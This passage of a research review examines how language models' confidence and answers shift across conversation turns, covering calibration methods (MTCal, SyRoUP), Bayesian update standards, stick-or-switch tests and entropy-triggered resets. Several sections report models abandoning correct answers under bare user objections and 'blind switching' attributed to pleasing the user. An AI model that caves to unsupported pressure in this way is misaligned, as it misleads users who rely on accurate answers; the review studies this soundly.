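| Length-normalised likelihood | 6.43 | 26.41 | 7.32 | 21.56 | 24.12 | 34.97 |
| Self-consistency | 19.77 | 28.10 | 32.98 | 30.10 | 20.94 | 21.79 |
| Verbalised confidence | 21.96 | 41.72 | 15.12 | 32.09 | 41.67 | 51.12 |
| P(True) | 22.87 | 32.47 | 18.19 | 22.37 | 32.75 | 43.53 |
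| MTCal (the study's remedy) | 5.04 | 2.31 | 5.39 | 6.39 | 5.18 | 6.07 |

On TriviaQA, the error of length-normalised likelihood (called "sequence likelihood" in the study) rose from 6.43% to 26.41%. Llama was overconfident after the challenge, so a threshold that worked for first answers would let through many wrong second answers.

Across the three models, the error of the four existing scores in the table rose after a challenge in 33 of 36 cases. The exceptions are self-consistency for Llama on SciQ, where the error fell from 32.98% to 30.10%, and verbalised confidence and P(True) for Gemma on Natural Questions, where it fell by less than a percentage point each. All three were badly calibrated before the challenge, so the falls don't make them good choices after it.

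In conversations where its confidence rose after the challenge, Llama had switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 23.7% of the time, averaged across the three datasets. A system that treated rising confidence as a sign of a better answer would accept these errors. But the figure alone doesn't show that rising confidence predicts them, which would require comparing it with the rate when confidence fell.

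### Scoring the new answer without the conversation

The study also scored later answers as if the model had given them directly in reply to the original question, without the intervening conversation. This lowered the second-turn error of Llama's likelihood from 26.41% to 8.13%, Qwen's from 33.38% to 24.65%, and Gemma's from 15.46% to 10.28%. These figures appear to be for TriviaQA, since the accompanying MTCal values mostly match those for that dataset.

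Much of the extra error therefore comes from how the conversation changes the probability of the answer. If a user writes "I would say the answer should be Bergen", the word "Bergen" becomes more probable whether or not it is correct. Computing the new answer's probability from the question alone removes this effect without any training. It also ignores anything useful the user said, so it would be a poor method when the challenge contains evidence.

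The format of the test may have exaggerated the problem. The prompt told the models to answer in one to four words at every turn and to give a bare reply to yes/no questions. Three of the eight challenges ask whether the model is sure. A model that replies "yes" is standing by its answer, but a judge comparing "yes" with the correct name or date could mark it wrong. The reply would then count as a confident error. "Yes" would also be an improbable answer to the original question, which could explain part of the improvement when the conversation is left out.

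### A separate target for each turn

MTCal trains a small neural network to turn the model's hidden states into a calibrated confidence. ECE is awkward to train on directly because sorting answers into bins is not a smooth operation. MTCal instead uses the accuracy of each bin as the target:

1. The program runs conversations with challenges and records the length-normalised likelihood of every answer.
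2. For each turn separately, it sorts the answers into bins by likelihood and computes the share of correct answers in each bin.
3. It averages the model's last-layer hidden states over the input tokens and passes the result to a network with two layers, which outputs a confidence.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between this confidence and the accuracy of the answer's bin. The language model itself doesn't change.

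Suppose answers with a likelihood between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct 80% of the time at the first turn and 45% of the time after a challenge. The network then learns to give them a confidence of about 0.80 at the first turn and 0.45 after the challenge.

The second-turn error was between 2.3% and 9.2% in all nine combinations of model and dataset. A version trained on bins that pooled all turns had second-turn errors of 11.6% to 21.3%. For Llama on SciQ, the pooled version's error was 6.23% over the whole dataset but 16.30% on the second turn, so the separate targets for each turn matter. A network trained on TriviaQA worked almost as well on the other two datasets as one trained on them.

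MTCal can have low calibration error without separating right answers from wrong ones well. The study also reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Always giving a confidence of 0.5 results in a Brier score of 0.25. For Llama, MTCal's scores were 0.20 to 0.23, which is modestly better.

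In one example, the model correctly names Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal's confidence is 0.65. Confidence rises to 0.69 and then 0.75 after two objections, because the model keeps giving the same answer. When the model switches to "Henry of Grosmont", confidence falls to 0.44. The rise can be justified, even though the objections add no facts, if answers that survive several challenges are more often correct. The challenges stop when the answer changes, so the data for later turns come only from conversations in which the model had kept its answer until then.

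ConfChat, a method from the same study, uses MTCal's confidence to choose the words of the answer. At each step, it takes the five most probable tokens and scores each as 0.4 times its probability plus 0.6 times its confidence. In later turns, it adds a token's first-turn score to its current score. Suppose the first token of "Oslo" scored 0.62 at the first turn and scores 0.45 after a challenge, while the first token of "Bergen" is a new candidate with 0.65. The totals are 1.07 and 0.65, so the model keeps "Oslo". ConfChat raised first-turn accuracy by an average of 1.3% and kept accuracy fairly stable over later turns.

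Favouring the first answer makes sense when users object without giving a reason, but it would work against a user who had supplied a correct fact, and these tests include no such users. Similarly, MTCal's targets reflect how often answers were right after these eight messages, so they would be wrong for a service whose users object mostly when the model has made a mistake.

### Comparing answers with and without a message

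Calibration is measured across many answers. To measure how one message affects one answer, a program can run the model with and without the message and compare the two answer distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence. In the Tuesday and Thursday example, the probability of Tuesday is 0.9 before the user says "Thursday". The table shows the divergence for three possible responses.

| How the model treats "Thursday" | Probability of Tuesday afterward | Divergence |
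|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.9 | 0 bits |
| Treats it as a conflict | 0.5 | 0.15 bits |
| Treats it as a revision | 0.1 | 0.53 bits |

The divergence is largest when the model treats "Thursday" as a revision, which leaves no conflict to resolve. It is 0 when the model overlooks the conflict. The divergence therefore measures how strongly the message affected the answer, not whether the message contradicted anything.

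Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, used the divergence for conflicts between a document and what a model learned in training. An earlier method, context-aware decoding, amplifies the document's influence on each token:

p(y) ∝ p_with(y) × [p_with(y) / p_without(y)]^α

The exponent α was a fixed number, but AdaCAD sets it at each step to the divergence between the two distributions, so a document that barely changes the distribution receives little amplification. The table shows the share of correct answers for the 2024 base model Llama 3 8B. NQ-SWAP contains documents altered to conflict with the original facts, while TriviaQA comes with its ordinary supporting documents.

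| Method | NQ-SWAP | TriviaQA | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 47.81% | 85.70% | 60.38% |
| Fixed α of 1 | 77.94% | 40.20% | 49.08% |
| AdaCAD | 62.34% | 82.50% | 62.53% |

The fixed exponent did best when the documents conflicted with the facts and very badly when they didn't. AdaCAD did well enough in both cases to have the highest average. Wang and colleagues also found that the divergence was lower on data without conflicts, reaching at most about 0.3 on question-answering data. This supports using the divergence to measure conflict between a document and trained knowledge, but doesn't show whether it also measures conflict between two statements in a conversation. Testing that would require comparing the divergence across labelled conflicts, revisions and harmless additions in conversations.

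Harmless additions are likely to be hard to distinguish from reversals by divergence alone, because a message that supplies a missing fact also changes the distribution. If a model assigns equal probability to four cities and the user then names one, the divergence is 0.55 bits. If the model moves from 0.9 probability for one city to 0.9 for another, it is 0.53 bits. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes a decoding method, CoCoA, that combines a different divergence with the change in entropy and with how clearly the new distribution favours one token. The change in entropy would separate these two examples, since entropy falls from 2 bits to 0 in the first and stays at 0.47 bits in the second.

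### How far confidence should move

None of these measures sets a standard for the right amount of change. Bayes' rule provides one if it is known how often users object to right and wrong answers. It multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(challenge | answer right) / P(challenge | answer wrong)

Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, which is odds of 4 to 1, and users dispute 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. After an objection, the odds fall to 4 × 0.1/0.3 = 1.33, so confidence should fall to 0.57. Suppose instead that the user quotes a timetable that contradicts the answer, which 2% of users would do if the answer were right and 50% if it were wrong. The odds then fall to 4 × 0.02/0.5 = 0.16, so confidence should fall to 0.14.

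If a program disputes every answer, it is equally likely to object whether the answer is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 0.8. Most of the bare objections in the MTCal experiment were of this kind, so confidence should also have stayed the same there. In ordinary use, even an objection without reasons is some evidence of a mistake. Repeating the same objection adds little, because a user who was mistaken the first time is likely to be mistaken again.

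*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models' updates with those prescribed by Bayes' rule. The main model was Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from 2025. It chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy of 50 to 100%. The adviser was fictional, so the experimenters could control both its answer and its accuracy. In some conditions, they hid Gemma's first answer from it before it chose again.

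They tracked confidence in the original answer. If that confidence is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, it should become

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

If a model is 0.9 confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.79 under Bayes' rule. If the same adviser agrees, it should rise to 0.95. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice and 1.10 times as much after agreeing advice. In the example, a fall 2.58 times as large would take confidence from 0.9 to 0.63.

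With two options, Bayes' rule favours switching only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's confidence. The table compares the adviser's accuracy with the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time. Below that confidence, Gemma switched more often.

| Stated accuracy of opposing advice | Threshold under Bayes' rule | Gemma's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
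| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is right half the time gives no information about a choice between two options, but Gemma usually followed such advice when its own confidence was below 0.77.

The standard is limited because it assumes that Gemma's initial confidence is correct and that the adviser's errors are independent of Gemma's. The prompt stated that both models had trained on the same dataset, so they might well make the same mistakes, and the exact ratios depend on their errors being independent. Real users also don't state how accurate they are.

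### When the first answer stays in view

In an ordinary chat, the model's first answer remains in the history, which makes the model less likely to change it. After opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer in 85% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. With neutral advice, which contained no recommendation, the visible answer alone made Gemma's confidence 0.21 higher on average than the value given by Bayes' rule. When the answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence after neutral advice matched that value almost exactly.

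Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias. It disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33% of the time when it was visible and 31% when it was hidden.

The boost from seeing the original answer and the overreaction to opposing advice partly cancel. After opposing advice, confidence in the original answer was 0.30 too low if the answer was hidden, but 0.09 too high if it was visible. Once Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost, Gemma still reacted to opposing advice about twice as strongly as Bayes' rule prescribes. A final confidence close to the standard can therefore result from two large errors in opposite directions, and correcting only one could make the final confidence less accurate. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B also gave opposing advice too much weight.

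### Switching to right and wrong suggestions

A test that includes only wrong suggestions from the user gives a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, therefore tested right suggestions too. Their "stick-or-switch" method spreads a multiple-choice question over several turns. The model first chooses between two options, and each later turn offers another option and asks the model whether to stick to its answer or switch.

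One test starts with the right answer and a wrong one, then adds the remaining wrong answers one at a time. The model succeeds if it still chooses the right answer at the end. A model that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each of three turns succeeds only 73% of the time. Another test starts with a wrong option and "none of the above". If the model chooses "none of the above", the next turn offers either the right answer or another wrong one.

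The table shows results for four of the seventeen models on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. The last two columns give the share of suggestions each model accepted after choosing "none of the above".

| Model | Correct, all options at once | Correct, options in turn | Accepted wrong suggestion | Accepted right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 4.2% | 93.1% |
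| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 15.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 38.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 49.2% | 47.7% |

GPT-4o and Llama accepted nearly the same share of right suggestions, but Llama accepted more than twice as many wrong ones as GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 came closest to changing its answer only when the suggestion was right, but it accepted about one in five wrong suggestions on the other two datasets.

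Qwen3 32B accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often. Guo and colleagues call this blind switching and attribute it partly to a tendency to please the user. Another possible explanation is that something in the format of the prompts or replies led the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen3 to choose at random. All three finished with about 6% correct on MedQA and 13% on the other two datasets, and choosing at random at every turn would give 6.25% after four turns and 12.5% after three. Across all seventeen models, accuracy on MedQA fell by an average of 16.4 percentage points when the options came one at a time, but without these three models the average fall was less than 8 points.

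Guo and colleagues also report that models abandon "none of the above" more easily than a right answer, with a fall of 32.4 points on MedQA. This comparison is unreliable because the starting figures for "none of the above" are identical to the models' accuracy on questions that include the right answer. They should be the rates at which the models chose "none of the above" when all the wrong options appeared together.

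Guo and colleagues measure answers rather than confidence and leave token probabilities to future work. A model might accept a wrong suggestion with a confidence of 0.51 or 0.99, and a warning triggered by low confidence would help only in the first case.

### Adjusting for the user's suggestion

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2025) tested whether uncertainty scores still predict errors when the user suggests an answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The suggestion was part of the original question, so the model had not yet given an answer. Some of the simulated users also stated how sure they were.

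The usual way to turn a raw score Z, such as the logarithm of an answer's probability, into a confidence P is Platt scaling:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = αZ + β

The values of α and β come from a small set of answers known to be correct or incorrect. Sicilia and colleagues propose SyRoUP, which uses different values depending on whether the user made no suggestion, or made one with no stated confidence, low confidence or high confidence. The same raw score can then correspond to a confidence of 0.8 when the user made no suggestion and 0.6 when the user made one.

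The next table shows results for factual and reasoning questions when users didn't state how confident they were. The Brier skill score is the share of the variation in correctness that the model's confidence explains, compared with always giving the average accuracy.

| Suggestions that were correct | Fall in Brier score due to suggestions | Skill score, Platt scaling | Skill score, SyRoUP |
|---|---|---|---|
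| 0% | 0.05 points | 6.47% | 7.34% |
| 25% | −0.58 points | 4.74% | 4.85% |
| 75% | 4.65 points | 2.62% | 7.32% |
| 100% | 10.21 points | 2.00% | 13.14% |

Sicilia and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates generally become more accurate when users make suggestions, because the Brier score falls (lower is better). But the skill score of Platt scaling was lowest when the Brier score had improved most. If users are always right and models usually follow them, most answers are correct, and even a constant confidence has a low Brier score. The improvement therefore probably comes mainly from answers becoming easier to predict, while the raw confidence score adds little to the prediction.

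SyRoUP's lead is largest when the presence of a user suggestion best predicts whether the answer is right. Sicilia and colleagues refitted the scaling for each share of correct suggestions, and a deployed system would need similar data about its own users. Like MTCal, SyRoUP learns to map raw scores to accuracies that can differ after a user has tried to influence the answer, but neither method checks whether the user's argument is good.

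### Who makes the claim and what supports it

*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) tested challenges of different strengths. Four models rated twelve health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each model then received a counter-claim that it had written, attributed to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The evidence given for the counter-claim ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial.

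Their measure, Trust Elasticity, is the number of points the model moves toward the counter-claim, divided by the product of the strength levels of the source and the evidence, each from 1 to 4. A move of two points counts as 2 when both are at their weakest, but only 0.125 when both are at their strongest. A high value can therefore show that a model gives in to weak challenges. A low value is harder to interpret, because a model can have a low average if it never moves or if it moves only for strong evidence.

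The models' confidence hardly changed on clearly false claims and changed more on claims that were exaggerated or too absolute. When evidence was weak, a more authoritative source alone produced larger changes. Giving some weight to the source is reasonable, since the World Health Organization is more reliable than an anonymous post, but the study has no Bayesian standard for the right weight.

For two open-weight models, Qi and Lerman also measured the entropy over the seven ratings, scaled from 0 to 1. They computed how much the entropy changed after the challenge and how far the model's stated confidence exceeded 1 minus its entropy. For example, a stated confidence of 0.9 with an entropy of 0.4 leaves a gap of 0.3. In Llama 3.3 70B, larger changes in entropy went with larger Trust Elasticity (correlation 0.19). In Qwen3.5 9B, only the gap was significantly related to Trust Elasticity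 (correlation 0.18). Each correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in Trust Elasticity, so neither measure would reliably predict whether a model will give way.

### Confidence after a misleading document

A knowledge conflict occurs when a document contradicts something the model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, tested this partly as a conversation. The history contained the model's earlier answer to a factual question, and the user then wrote that they had found a source with a different answer, which was always wrong. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a final answer. Other versions of the test presented the document and question together.

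Models reported lower confidence when they followed the document than when they kept to the correct answer. The averages were 2.98 and 4.42 for obscure facts, and 4.02 and 4.84 for well-known facts. The relationship was weak, however. In six of the eight models, the correlation between confidence and following the document was between −0.16 and −0.23 across all conditions. It was near zero for both versions of Claude, because the direction of the relationship changed with the instructions.

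A low rating can be a useful warning, but models differ in how often they give one. In the conversations about obscure facts, Llama 4 Maverick followed the wrong document with a rating of 1 or 2 in 47% of cases, GPT-4o in 6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1%. Gemini chose the highest rating 91% of the time across the experiment, so its ratings could rarely serve as a warning. The models also gave the rating after writing their reasoning, so it may partly reflect the argument they had just made. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the correlations need replication.

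In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found that models can also be wrong without a visible rise in uncertainty. They gave Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 1 9B questions with no passage, a correct passage or a passage that another model had rewritten to be misleading. Each model answered each question fifteen times in each condition. For many questions that a model had mostly answered correctly without a passage, the misleading passage made most answers wrong while measured uncertainty stayed low.

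They calculated this uncertainty from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

uncertainty = K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

The sum runs over the K highest logits aₖ. Logits of 10 and 8 give 2/20 = 0.10, while logits of 20 and 18 give 2/40 = 0.05, even though both pairs produce the same relative probabilities. The measure thus treats large logits as strong evidence, which is an assumption about how the model works.

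The plotted comparison also uses only the least uncertain tokens in each answer. These could be routine words, with low uncertainty even if the model was uncertain about the name or date that mattered. The result is therefore stronger evidence that this score can miss an error than that the model was confident in the whole answer. A classifier that Zhou and colleagues trained on the hidden states of selected tokens detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did.

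## Whether one score can tell the two kinds apart

A missing detail can turn into a contradiction within a turn or two. Suppose a user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then says he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. If the model answers "three hours", it has assumed that none melt. The user then adds that two melt every 15 minutes, which means Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The user has said nothing inconsistent, but the new detail contradicts the model's reply, so a history that was underspecified now contains a conflict.

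### Requests split over several turns

The snowball problem is an example from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, in which Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when a request arrives in pieces. They split about 600 requests from existing benchmarks. The tasks were writing code, database queries, software commands, table captions and summaries, and solving math problems. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fit the conversation. The model being tested could answer at any turn, and only its best answer counted.

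In the version published at ICLR 2026, Laban and colleagues report more than 200,000 simulated conversations with fifteen models, from Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did worse on every task when the request was split across several turns, and the average score fell by 39%. When a single prompt listed all the pieces, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

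Each model attempted each request ten times in each format. From the scores S₁ to S_N, which run from 0 to 100, Laban and colleagues compute three measures:

average performance = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 points to about 50. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mainly become less reliable rather than less able.

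The scoring affects this division because answers in four of the six tasks are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose a model solves a request in all ten runs when it sees the whole request, but in only five when it sees the pieces. Its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Both numbers would be the same if it solved the request from the pieces in only two runs. The small fall in aptitude therefore means models could still solve most requests occasionally.

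Unreliability also differs from uncertainty at a particular turn. It compares the outcomes of whole conversations, so it can be high even if the model was confident throughout each one. Random sampling is not its only cause. At temperature 0, a model picks the most probable token almost every time. With both the model and the simulated user at this setting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still had an unreliability of about 30 on split requests, compared with 3 and 7 on whole requests.

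### Signs that early guesses cause the loss

Laban and colleagues suggest that models fill gaps with assumptions, which then conflict with what the user says later. On code and math, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Part of this difference may come from the study's design. A conversation ends as soon as an answer is right, so if the fifths refer to its actual length, a successful first attempt always falls in the last fifth.

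A comparison of formats provides better evidence. The table shows average scores on the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Format | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one prompt | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces over several turns, earlier ones repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Pieces over several turns, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

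In the last row, the user's final message contains every piece, just as the single prompt does in the second row, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower. The drop is therefore due to the earlier conversation, which includes the model's own wrong answers. The length of that history may also contribute.

When the user revealed a ten-sentence document for translation two sentences at a time, neither model did worse than with the whole document. Each new pair of sentences extends the translation without changing what came before, so the model never has to revise a guess. In programming, by contrast, even the correct solutions that models reached over several turns were 27% longer than those they wrote from a whole request, as would be expected if models kept parts of earlier attempts that they no longer needed.

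### The intent-mismatch explanation

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that models can still do the task but misjudge what the user wants. They write the response as the same kind of sum as Kirchhof and colleagues, with intents in place of tasks. In each term, one factor describes how well the model carries out a known intent, and the other describes how well it infers the intent.

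Because users leave out details, the model assumes they mean what an average user would mean. The simulated users also rarely object to a wrong answer. They just add the next detail, which the model may take as approval of what it has said so far. Liu and colleagues consider early answers a reasonable result of training models to be helpful.

They tested GPT-4o-mini and two newer models on the four tasks with right and wrong answers. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.7% on whole requests to 48.5% on split ones, so the problem isn't limited to models from 2024 and early 2025. (The paper's four task scores for whole requests average 91.1%, slightly below the figure it reports.)

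The proposed remedy uses the model a second time, as a mediator that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The mediator follows written guidelines, generated with another prompt by comparing failed conversations with successful single requests. It raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 60.8% to 81.9%. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 53.6% to 73.9% with the mediator, but only to 56.5% with a memory system that retrieves facts about the user.

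Liu and colleagues argue that the entropy of the user's intent stays high because the history lacks the necessary information, but they do not measure this entropy. The argument also fits poorly with their benchmark, where the user has stated every detail by the last turn. The mediator succeeds without asking the user for anything more. One of its guidelines is to collect the user's details and ignore the assistant's replies, which removes the model's guesses. Its success therefore supports Laban and colleagues' explanation at least as much as Liu and colleagues' own.

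Liu and colleagues also cite a performance loss of about 60%, nearly constant across models, as evidence. In Laban and colleagues' results, that figure appears to be the share of performance that models kept, not the share they lost.

Under both explanations, a model can be confidently wrong. It may have assumed the intent of an average user or stuck to its own earlier answer. In either case, its sampled answers could agree with one another, so entropy would be low even though the user needs a warning.

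### Resetting the conversation when entropy jumps

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, start from the opposite assumption, that a model's entropy jumps when it loses track of a conversation. Their method works as follows:

1. After each reply, the program computes the average token entropy and subtracts the average from the previous turn.
2. If the rise exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one prompt.
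3. A new session, with no access to the old conversation, answers this prompt.
4. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer.

For example, GPT-4o has a threshold of 0.3. A rise from 0.40 to 0.75 triggers a reset, but a larger rise from 0.40 to 1.00 in three steps of 0.20 does not.

To set each model's threshold, Khalid and colleagues ran the model on about 80 turns from split math problems, recorded the changes in entropy, and chose the percentile that roughly matched its accuracy on whole problems. GPT-4.1 solves about 90% of whole problems, so its threshold is the 90th percentile, or 0.2. Each model keeps the same threshold for every task. Matching the percentile to accuracy is only loosely justified, because a model that fails 10% of problems needn't lose track at 10% of turns. In a later check on Llama 3.1 8B, however, the chosen threshold of 0.03 did at least as well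 as 0, 0.05 and 0.08 on all three tasks tested.

Khalid and colleagues ran five models on five of Laban and colleagues' six tasks. They report that, compared with ordinary split conversations, average performance rose by 56.6%, aptitude rose by 24.7%, and unreliability fell by 35.3%. GPT-4o's average score rose from 51.4 to 75.6, close to the 79.2 it achieved with all the pieces in one prompt.

These comparisons are weaker than they look because Khalid and colleagues reused Laban and colleagues' figures for ordinary conversations instead of rerunning the conversations. They also ran each request three times instead of ten, and fewer runs make a model look more reliable. If a model has an even chance of solving a request, its expected unreliability is about 98 with ten runs and 60 with three, using the usual interpolation between percentiles, a 39% drop with no change in the model. Using fewer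 runs also lowers measured aptitude, so it can't explain the rise in aptitude.

The reported number of resets raises another problem. Requests average about six pieces, so the published rates can be converted into resets per 100 requests.

| Model | Pieces per reset | Resets per 100 requests | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 12 | 24.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 38 | 16 | 21.0 points |
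| GPT-4o-mini | 29 | 21 | 27.5 points |
| Phi-4 | 7 | 86 | 22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 120 | 22.1 points |

A reset can turn at most one failed conversation into a success. GPT-4o had about 12 resets per 100 requests, so resets could have added at most about 12 points, half of the reported gain. The gains are also similar across models, even though Llama reset about ten times as often as GPT-4o. If the published rates are averages over all conversations, something other than the resets must have produced part of the improvement. Differences between the two teams' simulations are one possible cause.

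A more direct test compared ERGO's entropy-triggered resets with random resets and with fixed resets after every five pieces. It used only Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 questions for each of three tasks. On software commands, ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 resets, while random resets gained 4.5 points and fixed resets gained 8.5, and both used more resets. On database queries, ERGO gained 40.0 points and fixed resets gained 26.1, but ERGO reset 96 times and the fixed schedule only 44. The results for software commands are therefore better evidence that the timing of resets matters.

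### What caused the jump

None of this shows why entropy rose. Khalid and colleagues did not label any turns as underspecified or contradictory. Entropy could have risen because the latest message opened a new question, because it contradicted the model's previous answer, or because the next step was harder. They did check whether longer replies caused the rises. In Phi-4, changes in entropy and reply length were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.01.

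A reset rewrites the user's messages, which removes the model's guesses but can't supply a detail the user never mentioned. If a reset helps, the earlier replies were probably part of the problem. However, fixed resets helped too, so this applies to long conversations in general and doesn't show that the guesses caused the jumps in entropy.

Testing whether contradictions themselves raise entropy requires text with the contradictions marked. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had models write stories of up to 10,000 words and used another model, o4-mini, to find passages that contradicted earlier ones. They then compared the average token entropy of those passages with that of the whole text.

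| Model | Whole text | Contradictory passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.14 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.07 bits | 1.28 bits |

Li and colleagues suggest using high entropy as an early warning to trigger a check, but a difference in average entropy doesn't show how many contradictions the warning would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. The whole text is also a poor baseline, because contradictions often involve names, dates and quantities, which may be harder to predict than ordinary narration even when they are correct. It would be better to compare contradictions with consistent passages about the same kinds of facts.

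The labels are also imperfect. In a separate test, the checking program found 55% of 1,000 planted errors. Its categories include shifts of tone and style, which don't count as contradictions in conversations. The models were also contradicting their own stories, with no user present. The result is consistent with entropy rising at contradictions, but it doesn't distinguish contradictions from other difficult passages.

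### Agreement built on an early error

A contradiction can also occur without high entropy. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) describe a model that gives the wrong profession for a historical figure and then writes a biography to match. The biographies they sample are very similar, so a measure based on agreement gives a low uncertainty score. But when they ask about the profession on its own in a new session, the answers vary.

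Their method uses this difference. It breaks a long answer into separate claims, writes up to three questions about each claim, and has the model answer them without seeing the original text. The model then estimates what percentage of the new answers contradict the claim or earlier claims. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average contradiction. If one question about a profession gives 80% contradiction and another gives 40%, the claim's faithfulness is 0.4.

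On a set of biographies, many about lesser-known people, average faithfulness ranged from 0.68 for a Mistral model to 0.93 for GPT-4o. On a set covering better-known subjects, all five models scored above 0.9. Models therefore built more on doubtful claims when the subject was obscure.

Fan and colleagues studied single long answers, but an early error can influence later text even more in a conversation, because the model's replies stay in the history. In the snowball example, every new sample after "three hours" starts from the same mistaken reply, so the samples may all repeat it or make the same faulty correction. A program could instead have the model answer from the user's messages alone, then compare the result with the answer it gave using the full history. Disagreement would suggest that the model's own replies were affecting the answer, but would not show which answer was right.

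Taken together, the findings place both missing and contradictory information at both ends of the entropy scale.

| | High entropy | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The model fills the gap differently each time | The model makes the same guess each time |
| Contradictory information | The model follows one statement in some answers and another in others | The model always follows the same statement or builds on its own early error |

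*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* found both patterns in the top row when it removed the context from questions. In the bottom row, the story results suggest that entropy is high at some contradictions, but a model that always follows the later of two conflicting messages would have no entropy there. Changing the threshold for an entropy score would change how many cases it flags, but not show which row they belong to.

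### A proposed test with four versions

No study described here compares uncertainty scores on labelled cases of both kinds in otherwise identical conversations. Such a test could use four versions of each task, combining complete or incomplete information with consistent or contradictory statements.

For example, the user first asks for a train from Oslo to Bergen and then writes, "I'm leaving on Friday." The third message gives either the time of day or an irrelevant preference. The fourth either repeats the day or contradicts it. All versions of the conversation have the same number of turns and almost the same length.

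| Version | Third message | Fourth message | Ideal entropy | Conflict measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, consistent | "I want a morning train." | "Friday is the day I'm leaving." | 0.10 bits | −0.71 bits |
| Incomplete, consistent | "I like a window seat." | "Friday is the day I'm leaving." | 1.10 bits | −0.71 bits |
| Complete, contradictory | "I want a morning train." | "Saturday is the day I'm leaving." | 1.00 bit | 1.47 bits |
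| Incomplete, contradictory | "I like a window seat." | "Saturday is the day I'm leaving." | 2.00 bits | 1.47 bits |

The figures assume four equally likely trains, one in the morning and one in the evening on each of the two days. Each statement about the day is right with probability 0.9, as in the Tuesday and Thursday example, and the statement about the time is always right. The conflict measure is from Jensen and colleagues.

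Entropy is nearly the same in the second and third versions, even for a system that updates its probabilities perfectly. The conflict measure is the same whether or not the time is missing. Neither number identifies all four versions, but the two together do.

The most important comparison is between the second and third versions, since each has exactly one fault. If a score's AUROC on this pair is near 0.5, it can't tell the two kinds apart. A higher AUROC doesn't prove that it can, because the faults may also differ in how many options they leave open. A missing time might leave eight possible trains while a contradiction leaves two, and entropy would then separate the versions by the number of options rather than the kind of fault. The test should therefore vary how many options each fault leaves open.

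The assistant's earlier replies should also be the same in every version, for instance "Noted." If the model generated them, a reply in the incomplete version might include a guessed time and create a conflict that isn't reflected in the label. Equal length matters because some scores change just because a conversation gets longer, as P(True) did in the placebo test. A fifth version, in which the user says the trip has moved to Saturday, would test whether a score distinguishes revisions from conflicts.

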